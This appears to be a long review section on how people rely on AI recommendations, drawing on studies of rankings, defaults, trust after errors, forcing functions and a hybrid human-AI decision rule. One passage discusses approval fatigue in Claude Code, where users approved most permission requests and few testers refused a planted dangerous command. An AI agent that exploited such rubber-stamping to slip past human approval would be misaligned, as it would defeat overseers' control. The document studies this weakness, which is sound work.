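A ranking affects which options people examine, even when they make the final choice themselves. Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024), in *The application of AI in digital HRM*, asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to act as recruiters. For each of two jobs, a dashboard they believed was run by AI ranked ten applicants, and participants had up to ten minutes to choose and rank the best five. In each list, the researchers had placed two applicants too high and one too low. Participants could detect these errors only by opening the detailed profiles.

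The applicant in first place got the most attention. For the first job, 36 participants opened that applicant's details more often than any other applicant's, and for the second job, 20 did. If participants had spread their attention evenly, each applicant's details would have been the most often opened for about nine participants. Applicants in the last three places got even less attention.

In 31 of the 186 selections, the participant decided from the overview without opening any details. All 31 contained at least one error. In the other selections, participants who divided their attention more evenly chose fewer unsuitable applicants, partly because they opened more details overall. This is a correlation, and careful participants may have both searched more evenly and judged better.

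Malin and colleagues interpret the uneven attention as status quo bias. The experiment can't establish that, because no group saw the applicants without a ranking. The top of any list attracts attention. The dashboard also displayed scores, and it was reasonable to look first at applicants with high scores if the scores were usually right. The ranking also wasn't a default in the strict sense, because participants had to select five people themselves.

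A better test of position would show everyone the same applicants and scores but randomise the order. Any difference in how often people chose an applicant would then come from the applicant's position. Removing the scores for some participants would show how much of the ranking's influence came from the information it gave.

It is easier to catch a bad option ranked too high than a good one ranked too low. Someone who reads only the top five profiles can notice an unsuitable applicant among them, but won't see a good applicant in eighth place. Similarly, a doctor who checks the top three diagnoses on a list can reject pneumonia if it doesn't fit, but may never consider a blood clot in the lung that the tool has ranked sixth.

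### Acting on approval or unless stopped

Some AI systems carry out tasks themselves, so the default is an action instead of an entry on a form. Long before there were AI agents, researchers in human factors, who study how people work with machines, distinguished management by consent from management by exception. Under management by consent, the system proposes an action and waits for approval, while under management by exception, it acts unless somebody stops it. The person can prevent the action in either case, but if she doesn't respond because she is busy, distracted or unsure, it goes ahead only under management by exception.

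Suppose a share *q* of the proposed actions are wrong. Carrying out a wrong action costs *H*, and delaying a right one costs *D*. If the person doesn't respond, waiting for approval has an average cost of (1 − *q*) × *D*, and going ahead has an average cost of *q* × *H*. Waiting is better when

*q* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *D*.

If 3% of actions are wrong, a wrong action has to be more than about 32 times as harmful as a delay. Giving a patient the wrong drug is easily that harmful, but filing a document in the wrong folder may not be.

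The calculation assumes that a person who isn't paying attention leaves the request unanswered. If she instead clicks "approve" without reading it, the action goes ahead unchecked. She is likely to do this when the system can't continue without an answer and most of its requests are harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue". Claude Code, the company's programming agent, originally asked users for approval by default before running a command or changing a file.

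Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Some users may have approved requests without checking them, but careful users would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were safe. At some point, 62% of users had turned the requests off or told the software not to ask again about a type of command.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these results to support its decision to replace most approval requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human approval works badly. The testers also had less to lose in a test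 environment than on their own projects. Even so, such a low refusal rate is hard to explain if most of them were reading the commands.

Users rejected plans much more often, turning down 39% of those that Claude Code presented for approval. They may read plans more carefully because plans come up less often and describe the whole task. But people also reject safe plans when they want something different, so the gap between 39% and 3% doesn't measure attention alone.

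None of these figures compares approval with a veto, because every request needed a click, whether the user agreed or not, and the two kinds of request differed in content. A study of the default would use the same commands in both conditions and randomise whether each one waits for approval or runs after a short delay unless the user stops it. It would also have to count the safe commands that people held up, because leaving every approval request unanswered would prevent damage but also stop useful work.

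## How earlier cases affect later decisions

The order effects described so far arise within a single case. Order also matters across cases, because a doctor who uses the same tool every day remembers how it did on earlier patients. Her trust in it on today's X-ray may depend on which of its mistakes she has noticed and when.

### Two sequences with the same accuracy

Suppose the pneumonia tool is right about six of the doctor's first ten patients, and she learns each time whether it was right. She starts by expecting it to be right 80% of the time, as if she had already seen it get four of five cases right. After each patient, she recalculates its share of right answers, including the five imagined cases.

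| Her estimate of the tool's accuracy | Wrong on patients 1–4, right on 5–10 | Right on patients 1–6, wrong on 7–10 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 80% |
| After patient 1 | 67% | 83% |
| After patient 4 | 44% | 89% |
| After patient 6 | 55% | 91% |
| After patient 10 | 67% | 67% |

Both sequences end at 67% because a running share does not depend on order. But a mistake on the first patient lowers her estimate by 13 points, and a mistake on the tenth by 5, because by then she has more cases to weigh it against.

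Early mistakes do lasting damage to her trust if they keep her from seeing the tool's later advice. If she stops consulting the tool once her estimate falls below 50%, she stops after the fourth patient and never learns that it would have been right about the next six. If the errors come late, she keeps consulting it throughout, and her trust is highest just before its first mistake.

Late errors could also lower her estimate more than early ones, if she gives recent cases extra weight. Suppose she moves her estimate a fifth of the way towards 100% after each right answer and a fifth of the way towards 0% after each wrong one. Her estimate then ends at 82% if the errors come early and 39% if they come late. Only experiments can show which pattern is closer to what people do.

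### Experiments that move the errors

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, showed 111 people 40 photographs of insects and similar animals, with labels that a computer had supposedly assigned. Nineteen labels were right and 21 were wrong. Half the participants saw all the correctly labeled photographs first, and the other half saw all the incorrectly labeled ones first. All participants rated their trust after every five photographs.

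The order of correct and incorrect labels affected only participants who had studied entomology. Those who saw the correct labels first began with high trust and lowered it as errors appeared. Those who saw the errors first began with low trust, which stayed low. Only 8 of these 27 participants described their trust as rising, although the last 19 labels were all correct. Novices trusted the system whichever came first and overestimated its accuracy, probably because they could not tell which labels were wrong.

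The experienced participants' average trust was much higher when the correct labels came first, but this is weak evidence that early errors count for more. In the pneumonia example, the doctor who sees the errors late also has the higher average estimate, although both sequences end at 67%. Participants' final beliefs are a better test, because by then both groups had seen the same photographs. The experienced participants' final estimates of the system's accuracy still depended on the order (p < 0.001). On a final trust questionnaire, the effect of order just missed significance (p = 0.055).

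In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021), 110 students used an AI system to check whether cooks in videos had followed kitchen rules. Some rules involved objects that the system recognised well, and others involved objects it often got wrong. Students who started with the objects it often got wrong made fewer mistakes about the rules, but they underestimated how well it recognised the objects it was good at. Explanations of the system's answers had no significant effect on the number of mistakes. The difference in mistakes may not come entirely from trust in the system, because students who started with its weaknesses also checked those rules while still fresh.

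Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, followed 201 people through three sessions held two days apart. In each session, participants twice had to find the one house out of 12 that met a client's requirements, and they could ask an AI system for a suggestion. The two suggestions in a session were either both right or both wrong, so there were eight possible sequences across the three sessions.

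Among people who had one good session out of three, those who had it first reported more trust on average than those who had it last (p = 0.013). But the first group gave all three of their ratings after the good session and the second group gave only one, so a difference is likely even if early sessions have no special influence. Among people who had two good sessions, the timing of the bad session made no significant difference to trust.

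Participants' behaviour is more informative. The table, calculated from the published usage rates, shows how many asked for help on the first task of the third session, before seeing any of that session's suggestions.

| Suggestions in the first two sessions | Asked for help at the start of the third |
|---|---|
| Right, then right | 75% |
| Wrong, then right | 65% |
| Right, then wrong | 58% |
| Wrong, then wrong | 48% |

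Slightly more people asked for help after a bad start followed by a good session than after the reverse, which is the opposite of what we would expect if first impressions dominated. However, each row covers only about 50 people, so the difference could easily be chance. The 48% combines two groups that had been treated identically up to that point, yet 63% of one group asked for help and only 33% of the other.

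*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies and reports the smallest effects. Its 713 participants checked whether an AI had drawn a box around the face in a blurred photograph, and moved the box if it was in the wrong place. In the first of two experiments, the AI was right on 60% of 40 photographs, but its accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for some participants and fell from 80% to 40% for others. When the AI was wrong and the face was hard to see, participants' boxes overlapped with the AI's by 19% if its errors had mostly come early and 24% if they had mostly come late. The order made almost no difference on easy photographs and did not affect participants' trust in the AI at the end.

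In the second experiment, participants completed two sessions and believed that the researchers had updated the AI in between. The AI's accuracy in the first session was 40%, 60% or 80%, but this did not affect how often people agreed with it in the second. They may have treated the updated AI as a new system.

The evidence that early errors have a special effect is modest. An early error can only influence people who notice it, and it seems to influence them most on later cases that they can't settle for themselves.

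### What feedback does

A doctor can notice an error because she knows enough to see it or because she later learns the right answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested the second case with language models in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 difficult two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of the questions with a model and could change their answers. For the first four discussions, the researchers told the model to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth discussion tested how this record affected the model's influence.

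| How often the model persuaded people | Always right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the right answer after each discussion | 67% | 21% |
| Participants did not learn the right answers | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the model's record made no reliable difference. The questions were so hard that people in an earlier test got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. Like the novices looking at insects, participants therefore had little knowledge of their own to judge the model by. They followed a human-first workflow, recording their own answers before seeing the model's, but a consistently wrong model still persuaded them about half the time.

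Reliance on the model started high and fell when people saw evidence of errors, rather than growing as the model gave correct answers. When people already expect a model to be right, an error changes their estimate more than a correct answer does. In the pneumonia example, one right answer raises the doctor's estimate by 3 points and one wrong answer lowers it by 13. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) similarly reports that people used an AI tool less after seeing more errors, with no significant difference between errors on easy and hard tasks. Unnoticed errors have no such effect. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who missed a flaw in a model's reasoning trusted the model about as much as people who had read flawless reasoning.

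### When experience teaches people to reject a good default

Feedback does not always improve decisions. In the experiments with recommended defaults by Roth and colleagues, participants made 100 choices and saw after each one what both options would have paid. For one group, the default always paid 0.1 points more. For the other, the alternative paid 1 point more in 90% of rounds and 10 points less in the remaining 10%. Its average disadvantage was therefore also 0.1 points:

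0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1.

The first group accepted the default 88% of the time when they had to click on it and 89% when it was already selected. The second group accepted it only 36% and 33% of the time, respectively, although it was better on average and protected them from large losses. The second group quickly learned to reject the default. When it was already selected, their acceptance fell from 90% at the start to 38% by the third round.

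Roth and colleagues suggest that this happens because people rely on a few past experiences that seem similar. If someone recalls five rounds at random, the chance that at least one includes the large loss is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The other 59% of the time, every round she recalls favours rejecting the default. The effect may be weaker elsewhere, because here the options changed places at random and the default label was the only way to tell them apart. For options with fixed positions, Roth and colleagues' model predicted that labelling the safer one as the default would still make people slightly more likely to choose it after 100 rounds.

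A pre-selected test for a rare but dangerous condition resembles the second group's default. It usually takes up time and finds nothing, so a doctor who judges it by her last few patients may start to deselect it, even if it does more good than harm overall.

### Why screening teaches so little

In screening, disease is rare and feedback is slow and incomplete. Suppose 5 of 1,000 people screened have cancer, and a tool flags 4of them along with 50 healthy people. When a disease is this rare, most flags are usually false. The radiologist soon learns about many of the 50 false alarms, because the patients she recalls have further tests. The missed cancer may not be found for a year or more, possibly at another hospital.

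She therefore learns from experience mostly that flags are wrong, and almost nothing about the scans that the tool did not flag. She could come to dismiss flags too readily and still trust the tool too much when it flags nothing. Reading more scans will not correct this unless somebody follows up the patients and tells her the results, preferably as totals over many cases, because the last few cases are too few to show how often rare events happen.

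### Errors that outlast the AI

Working with a tool can also change how people decide without it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), participants classified images of tissue as diseased or healthy by whether most cells were dark or light. They received advice presented as coming from an AI, which was correct on most images but always wrong on one type, in which 40% of the cells were dark and 60% were light. In the third experiment, 197 people classified 40 images with the AI and 40 without it. Some started with the AI and others started without it.

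| Error rate on the type the AI always got wrong | First 40 images | Next 40 images |
|---|---|---|
| With AI, then without | 37% | 33% |
| Without AI, then with | 7% | 37% |

People who had used the AI kept making its mistake almost as often after they stopped receiving its help. They were also more likely to extend the mistake to new images with equal numbers of dark and light cells. In an earlier experiment with 199 people, the error rate fell more after the AI's help ended, from 35% to 18%, but was still higher than the 5% rate among people who had never used it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* also reports that people who repeatedly interact with a biased AI become more biased themselves.

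People who started unaided correctly classified nearly all the difficult images, but once the AI's advice appeared, they made as many errors as the other group. They had practised on a block of images without advice, however, rather than judging each case before seeing the AI's advice on it. The participants were not clinicians. The experiment also does not show how long the habit lasts, because the other group saw the unaided images immediately after the ones with advice.

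Telling people about the AI's errors beforehand helps somewhat. In the first experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 175 students did a similar task. Those who had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong made errors on 13% of the images it got wrong, compared with 20% for those who had read that 80% were correct and 29% for those who had read neither. After the AI's help ended, the rates were 7%, 13% and 19%, but these differences were not significant. The uninformed students estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, and still followed its wrong advice the most, so people can evidently know how often a tool is wrong without knowing when to check it.

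### Case order as a design problem

Vicente and Matute kept the AI's errors out of the first few images in both studies, so that a bad first impression would not put people off. Dratsch and colleagues likewise opened their 2023 mammography experiment with ten correct suggestions. This is a sensible way to study what people do once they trust a tool, but the correct opening suggestions may create some of the reliance that the experiment then measures. If a tool is right 80% of the time and its errors fall at random, only about 11% of users (0.8¹⁰) would see ten correct answers at the start. Overreliance in such an experiment may therefore be higher than it would be among most users.

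Researchers who want to estimate typical reliance should shuffle the cases separately for each participant. A single random order is not enough, because every participant would then see each error at the same point. Separate shuffling stops the influence of earlier cases from favouring one workflow over another, though it does not remove that influence. Researchers can also record where each error fell and check whether reliance changed after it.

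Carry-over can also bias studies in which the same doctors work both with and without AI. If the unaided cases come second, the doctors may repeat the tool's mistakes, which would make the tool look less harmful than it is. Randomising the order lets researchers detect this problem but does not remove it, so the best unaided baseline comes from doctors who have not yet used the tool.

A hospital also chooses which examples staff see first when it introduces a tool. A demonstration that shows only successes gives them an opening run of correct advice, while one that dwells on failures may make experts reluctant to use the tool. Nourani and colleagues suggest showing new users both right and wrong answers at the start, and explaining the errors to novices, who might not recognise them.

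## Workflows that delay the recommendation or keep judgements independent

Besides choosing which examples staff see first, a hospital can change when, or whether, a doctor sees the tool's advice on each case. Researchers have tried five main changes. The table applies them to the doctor whose own estimate of the chance of pneumonia is 30% and the tool whose estimate is 70%.

| Change to the workflow | In the pneumonia case | Problem it targets |
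|---|---|---|
| Require an initial judgement | The doctor enters 30% before the software shows 70% | Anchoring on the tool's figure |
| Give advice on request | The 70% appears only if she clicks a button | Taking in advice without having any question in mind |
| Impose a wait | The 70% appears after 30 seconds | Deciding before she has examined the X-ray |
| Withhold advice on some cases | The 70% appears only on X-rays where advice is likely to improve her answer | Wrong advice where the tool is weak |
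| Support reasoning without naming an answer | The software marks a cloudy patch or suggests a blood test, but gives no diagnosis | Starting from a conclusion and looking for reasons to accept it |

Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing functions" for requiring people to make their own judgement first, showing advice only on request, and making people wait for it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" interrupts a hasty decision. The idea assumes that people accept wrong advice because they don't think about it enough, so a delay will not help a doctor who has thought hard and still can't tell that the advice is wrong.

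These changes can also increase underreliance. A doctor who is sure of her 30% estimate may never click the button to see the AI's recommendation, and one who has entered her estimate may be slow to revise it, for the reasons described earlier.

### Early tests

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, ran one of the first large comparisons. Online workers estimated the risk that a defendant released before trial would miss court or be arrested again (1,156 people), or that a borrower would not repay a loan (732 people). Some worked alone. Others saw a statistical model's prediction from the start, or saw it only after entering their own. Each estimate earned a score of

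1 − (prediction − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.75.

| Average score | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| AI-first | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Human-first, initial judgement | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Human-first, final decision | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

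The human-first group made the most accurate final decisions in both tasks, by a small but statistically significant margin over the AI-first group (p = 0.04 and p = 0.02). However, most of its advantage over people without advice was already present in participants' initial judgements, made before they saw the model's prediction for that case. Green and Chen suggest that participants had learned from the model's predictions on earlier cases.

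Much of what participants learned from that training may have been how often defendants broke the terms of their release. About 32% of the defendants in the sample did, so a participant who answered 30% every time would have scored about 0.78, as much as the human-first group. The AI-first group could have learned this too, but people may notice a correction more when they have just committed to a different number.

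The study doesn't report overreliance and underreliance separately, but it found that the human-first group gave the model's prediction no more weight when it was accurate than when it was inaccurate. The human-first order therefore improved average accuracy but didn't help people judge when to trust the model.

Another group in the same experiment saw the AI-first screen with the model's prediction already selected as the answer. Comparing them with the group that saw this screen without a preselected answer isolates the effect of the default, because both groups had the same information. Their accuracy did not differ significantly. The default could still have influenced people by making them more likely to accept both correct and incorrect predictions.

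Buçinca and colleagues tested three forcing functions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer first, which they could then revise.

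| Share choosing the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals the AI got right (calculated from the other rows) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, 64% of people who immediately saw its suggestion followed it, compared with 48% of those in the forcing conditions. Forcing therefore reduced overreliance, but it also seems to have made people reject or overlook more correct suggestions, since their accuracy was about five points lower on meals where the AI was right. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the two effects on overall accuracy nearly cancelled out.

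The five-point loss is approximate because it comes from rounded averages, and nobody tested it for significance. There is better evidence that forcing did not undo the harm of wrong advice. On the meals the AI got wrong, people with no AI were right almost twice as often as people in the forcing conditions. The experiment found no significant differences between the button, the wait and the required first answer, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the others. Participants rated the forcing interfaces as more complex.

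### Mixed results since then

Forcing functions do not always reduce overreliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among participants low in "need for cognition", a psychological measure of how much somebody enjoys effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues also found that the benefit of forcing functions depended on this trait.

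Advice on request has a similar weakness. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training worked through six written cases and could consult GPT-4o if they wished. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either correct suggestions or suggestions with serious errors. About 70% consulted the model, and those assigned to the flawed advice scored significantly lower, so making the advice optional did not prevent overreliance. It may have reduced overreliance, but the trial could not test this because it had no group that always saw the advice. Without that group, it also could not measure underreliance, since physicians who never opened the advice could not benefit when it was right.

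### Cues about when to doubt the advice

Another approach is to let physicians see the advice when they want it, but add a warning about its reliability. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

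Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to set their expectations, and a traffic light for the particular case. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models would rate their confidence in the recommendation. The light would be red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between.

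Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The published abstract reports only this average across flawed and correct recommendations. Half the recommendations were flawed, so if the cues had no effect on cases with correct advice, they must have raised scores on the flawed cases by about 15 points. If they also made physicians doubt some correct advice, the gain on the flawed cases must have been larger. Any loss from increased underreliance was therefore smaller than the gain, at least with this share of flawed recommendations. With a tool that is right 90% of the time, unnecessary doubts would lower the average score much more.

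Unlike a delay, the cues give the physician new information. A red light is in effect a second opinion from other models, so it may help even if she thinks no harder. The light may also have worked better in the trial than it would in practice, because other models can probably spot an error that a researcher has planted but may share the mistakes that ChatGPT makes on its own. One of the three models in the registered plan was GPT-5.1, which would be rating advice much like its own.

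### Support that stops short of an answer

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested a tool that helps people assess their options without choosing one for them. In a flight simulator, 32 professional pilots had to decide where to land when they could not reach their destination. All of them had a table of nearby airports with the weather, runway conditions and remaining fuel. The researchers divided them into four groups of eight:

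- One group had only the table.
- One group also received up to three recommended airports once the emergency began.
- One group had "continuous support", which highlighted possible problems such as a wet runway throughout the flight but recommended nothing.
- One group had highlights during normal flight and recommendations in the emergency.

The main test of overreliance was a flight to Hamburg, where a power cut had closed the airport. The system favoured nearby Hanover but did not account for the many other Hamburg-bound planes that would go there too. The researchers counted pilots as overreliant if they chose Hanover without considering this traffic.

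| Support | Overreliant pilots |
|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

Recommendations increased overreliance compared with the table alone (p = 0.02, one-sided). The evidence that continuous support is safer than recommendations is much weaker, because the groups with AI support differed by only two or three pilots.

Half the pilots with continuous support chose Hanover even though the system had not recommended it to them. Pilots who asked learned that the airline preferred Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf, but this gave them no reason to choose Hanover over Berlin. The highlighting may have given them one, because the system marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red. Several pilots found the red hard to ignore even though they considered the wet runway harmless. A tool can steer people towards an option through what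 it highlights, even without recommending it. Similarly, an X-ray tool that marks a cloudy patch makes pneumonia more likely to come to mind.

The study did not measure underreliance. In another scenario, an engine failure, the system recommended a good airport, and 30 of the 32 pilots chose it. But seven of the eight pilots without AI support also chose it, so the recommendation could hardly have improved the pilots' choices.

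Continuous support seemed to help pilots use recommendations faster. When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, pilots with both continuous support and recommendations decided 82 seconds faster on average than pilots with recommendations alone (p = 0.07). Many of them had already planned where they would land in an urgent case, so they needed the recommendation only to confirm the plan. Planning ahead in this way has some of the benefit of a human-first workflow without adding a step during the emergency. Some pilots suggested going further and showing recommendations only after they had decided. One compared this with a captain who keeps quiet about his preference so that the first officer will give an honest opinion.

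Zhang and colleagues also describe a tool that directs pathologists to areas of tissue that may contain a tumour, without showing its own assessment of whether they do. Its designers set it to mark too many areas rather than too few. A pathologist who finds no tumour in the marked areas can then be fairly confident that there is none in the rest, provided the tool misses very little.

A tool can also suggest a diagnosis and help the doctor check it. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024), 69 physicians diagnosed chest X-rays. For some X-rays, the AI gave its diagnosis along with four confirmed examples of that disease for comparison.

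| Physicians' accuracy | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| AI diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
| AI diagnosis with example images | 69% | 27% |

The example images may have reduced underreliance a little, though the five-point gain is well within the margin of error. They did not improve accuracy when the AI was wrong. Physicians rarely diagnosed those X-rays correctly even without AI, so they may have lacked the knowledge to catch the mistakes.

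A language model's reasoning may be easier to check than its conclusion. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that physicians benefited more from step-by-step reasoning than from a list of possible diagnoses. The reasoning seems to have helped them judge whether the model was right, which could make them less likely both to accept wrong advice and to reject correct advice.

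### Advising only where it helps

Whether advice improves decisions depends on the type of case. Suppose that on some type of X-ray the doctor is right with probability *p* and the tool with probability *q*, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, she adopts correct advice in a share *h* of cases and wrong advice in a share *f*. Showing her the advice then changes her accuracy by

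(1 − *p*) × *q* × *h* − *p* × (1 − *q*) × *f*.

The first part is the mistakes that the advice corrects, and the second is the correct answers it overturns.

Using ten existing datasets, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Beyond AI advice* that people who disagreed with an AI adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. At those rates, advice helps a doctor who is right 70% of the time if the tool is right more than 58% of the time. A tool less accurate than she is can still help because she keeps most of her own answers and is somewhat more likely to give up the wrong ones. For a type of X-ray she reads correctly 90% of the time, the tool has to be right more than 84% of the time. A hospital could use such thresholds to decide when to withhold the tool's advice, though the rates would differ between tools and between groups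 of doctors.

*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) reports an experiment on selective advice that used risk predictions for criminal defendants. Participants assessed 50 defendants each. One group received advice only when a trained policy predicted that it would help. Other groups received it at random, always after their initial judgement, or not at all. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) summarise the results as evidence that restricting advice can preserve the different strengths of the person and the algorithm.

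In an experiment by McLaughlin and Spiess, participants made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with help from one of several algorithms. The most successful one aimed its recommendations at cases where people were uncertain, because its designers assumed people would follow advice only then. Participants who used it made better decisions than both people without help and the best algorithm alone. This is a stronger result than most in this field, where people with AI advice usually do worse than the AI alone.

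Such a tool needs different training data, because it has to learn where doctors go wrong as well as which patients have pneumonia. If the hospital has records only of unaided decisions, the tool has to rely on assumptions about how doctors will respond to advice. Silence can also lead to omission errors if doctors take it to mean that the X-ray is normal.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

All these workflows rely on the doctor to tell good advice from bad. Berger and colleagues propose a rule that removes this reliance, the hybrid confirmation tree. A doctor and the AI each answer the question without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second doctor, also without AI advice, judges the case, and that judgement is final.

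Suppose both doctors are right with probability *p*, the AI is right with probability *q*, and all errors are independent. The final answer is right in three situations:

- the first doctor and the AI are both right: *pq*
- the first doctor is right, the AI is wrong and the second doctor is right: *p*²(1 − *q*)
- the first doctor is wrong, the AI is right and the second doctor is right: (1 − *p*)*qp*

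The tree's accuracy is *pq* + *p*²(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*qp*. For *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.8, this is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 0.826, or 82.6%. The first doctor and the AI disagree in *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q* = 38% of cases. The tree gives the same result as a majority vote of two doctors and the AI, but the hospital needs the second doctor only when her vote can change the outcome.

In a human-first workflow with the same doctor and the same AI, she would get advice instead of a second doctor. At the rates in the ten datasets, she would keep her correct answer against wrong advice 80% of the time and adopt correct advice 34% of the time. Her accuracy would be

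0.56 + 0.14 × 0.80 + 0.24 × 0.34 = 0.754.

| Workflow | Accuracy in the example |
|---|---|
| One doctor alone | 70% |
| Human-first advice | 75% |
| Three doctors voting, without AI | 78% |
| AI alone | 80% |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 83% |

The row for three doctors shows that a good part of the tree's advantage over a single doctor comes from having more people involved. If doctors are right 70% of the time, the tree beats the AI alone only when the AI is right less than about 84% of the time, because the second doctor would overrule a better AI too often. If the doctors are right 80% of the time, that limit rises to 94%.

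### Why advice does worse in the example

The human-first doctor falls short for two reasons, which Berger and colleagues separate using signal detection theory. This treats correct advice as a signal that people try to tell apart from wrong advice. Their ability to do so is

*d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*),

and their general reluctance to take advice is

*c* = −[*z*(*h*) + *z*(*f*)] / 2,

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. A *d′* of 0 means that people can't tell good advice from bad, and a positive *c* means that they tend to reject advice whatever its quality. For adoption rates of 34% and 20%, *d′* is 0.43 and *c* is 0.63. People were slightly better than chance at recognising correct advice, and they were reluctant to take any.

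In the example, most of the lost accuracy comes from the doctor's reluctance to accept advice. A doctor with the same *d′* could raise her accuracy from 75% to about 80% just by accepting advice more readily. Her accuracy would peak when she adopted 93% of the correct advice and 85% of the wrong advice that contradicted her. That is a great deal of overreliance, but it would improve her accuracy because the AI is right in 24 of every 38 disagreements. An intervention that only made her more sceptical would make her less accurate. To go much beyond 80%, she would have to get better at recognising which advice is correct.

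### Results on ten datasets

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during colonoscopies, spotting deepfake videos and predicting rearrests. For each case, they worked out what the tree would have decided using the AI's answer and the answers of each possible pair of people who had judged the case without AI. They compared these results with the actual decisions of people who had received AI advice.

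The tree was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The average gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The first person and the AI disagreed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and each of those cases needed a second person.

Four of the datasets also included AI advice with explanations, in 16 versions in total. The tree did better than 11 of them, about as well as two and worse than three. The three that did better than the tree all came from a task in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People were right only 51% of the time without help, so the second person was little better than chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time.

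The tree and the advised person make different mistakes when the first answer conflicts with the AI's.

| In disagreements | Person with AI advice | Second person in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: final answer agrees with it | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: final answer rejects it | 80% | 47% |

In the terms used for advice, the tree reduces underreliance from 66% to 29% but raises overreliance from 20% to 53%. The second person never sees the AI's answer, so she doesn't rely on it. When the AI is wrong, she still gives the same wrong answer about half the time because some cases are hard for everybody.

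This also shows that errors were not independent, although the formula assumes they are. If they had been, the second person would have been equally accurate in both rows. Replacing 70% with the observed rates of 71% and 47% lowers the tree's accuracy in the example from 82.6% to 79.6%. That is still four points better than human-first advice, but no better than AI alone.

The averages across the ten datasets support the same conclusion. The AI's answer differed from the first person's and was right in about 21% of all cases, and differed and was wrong in about 13%. Following the AI in every disagreement would therefore produce about 21 correct answers per 100 cases. The tree also produces about 21 (21 × 0.71 + 13 × 0.47). This calculation is rough because it uses rounded averages, and the comparison varied between datasets. But it suggests that the tree mainly brought human decisions up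 to the AI's level of accuracy, while ensuring that at least one person had independently reached every final answer.

### Who should break the tie

Everyone gained from the tree on average, but the least accurate people gained most. In the five datasets where the same people had worked with and without advice, the tree beat AI advice by 8 points when the first person was a low performer, 3.2 when they were a middling one and 1.9 when they were a high one.

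The second person's skill made a larger difference. The tree beat AI advice by 17, 9.7 and 5.6 points when a high performer broke the ties, but was one to three points worse than advice when a low performer did. A hospital could therefore have trainees read all the X-rays and call on a senior radiologist only for disagreements. She would spend her time on the harder cases, but would need enough of it to read between a fifth and a half of all the X-rays.

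### What the simulation leaves out

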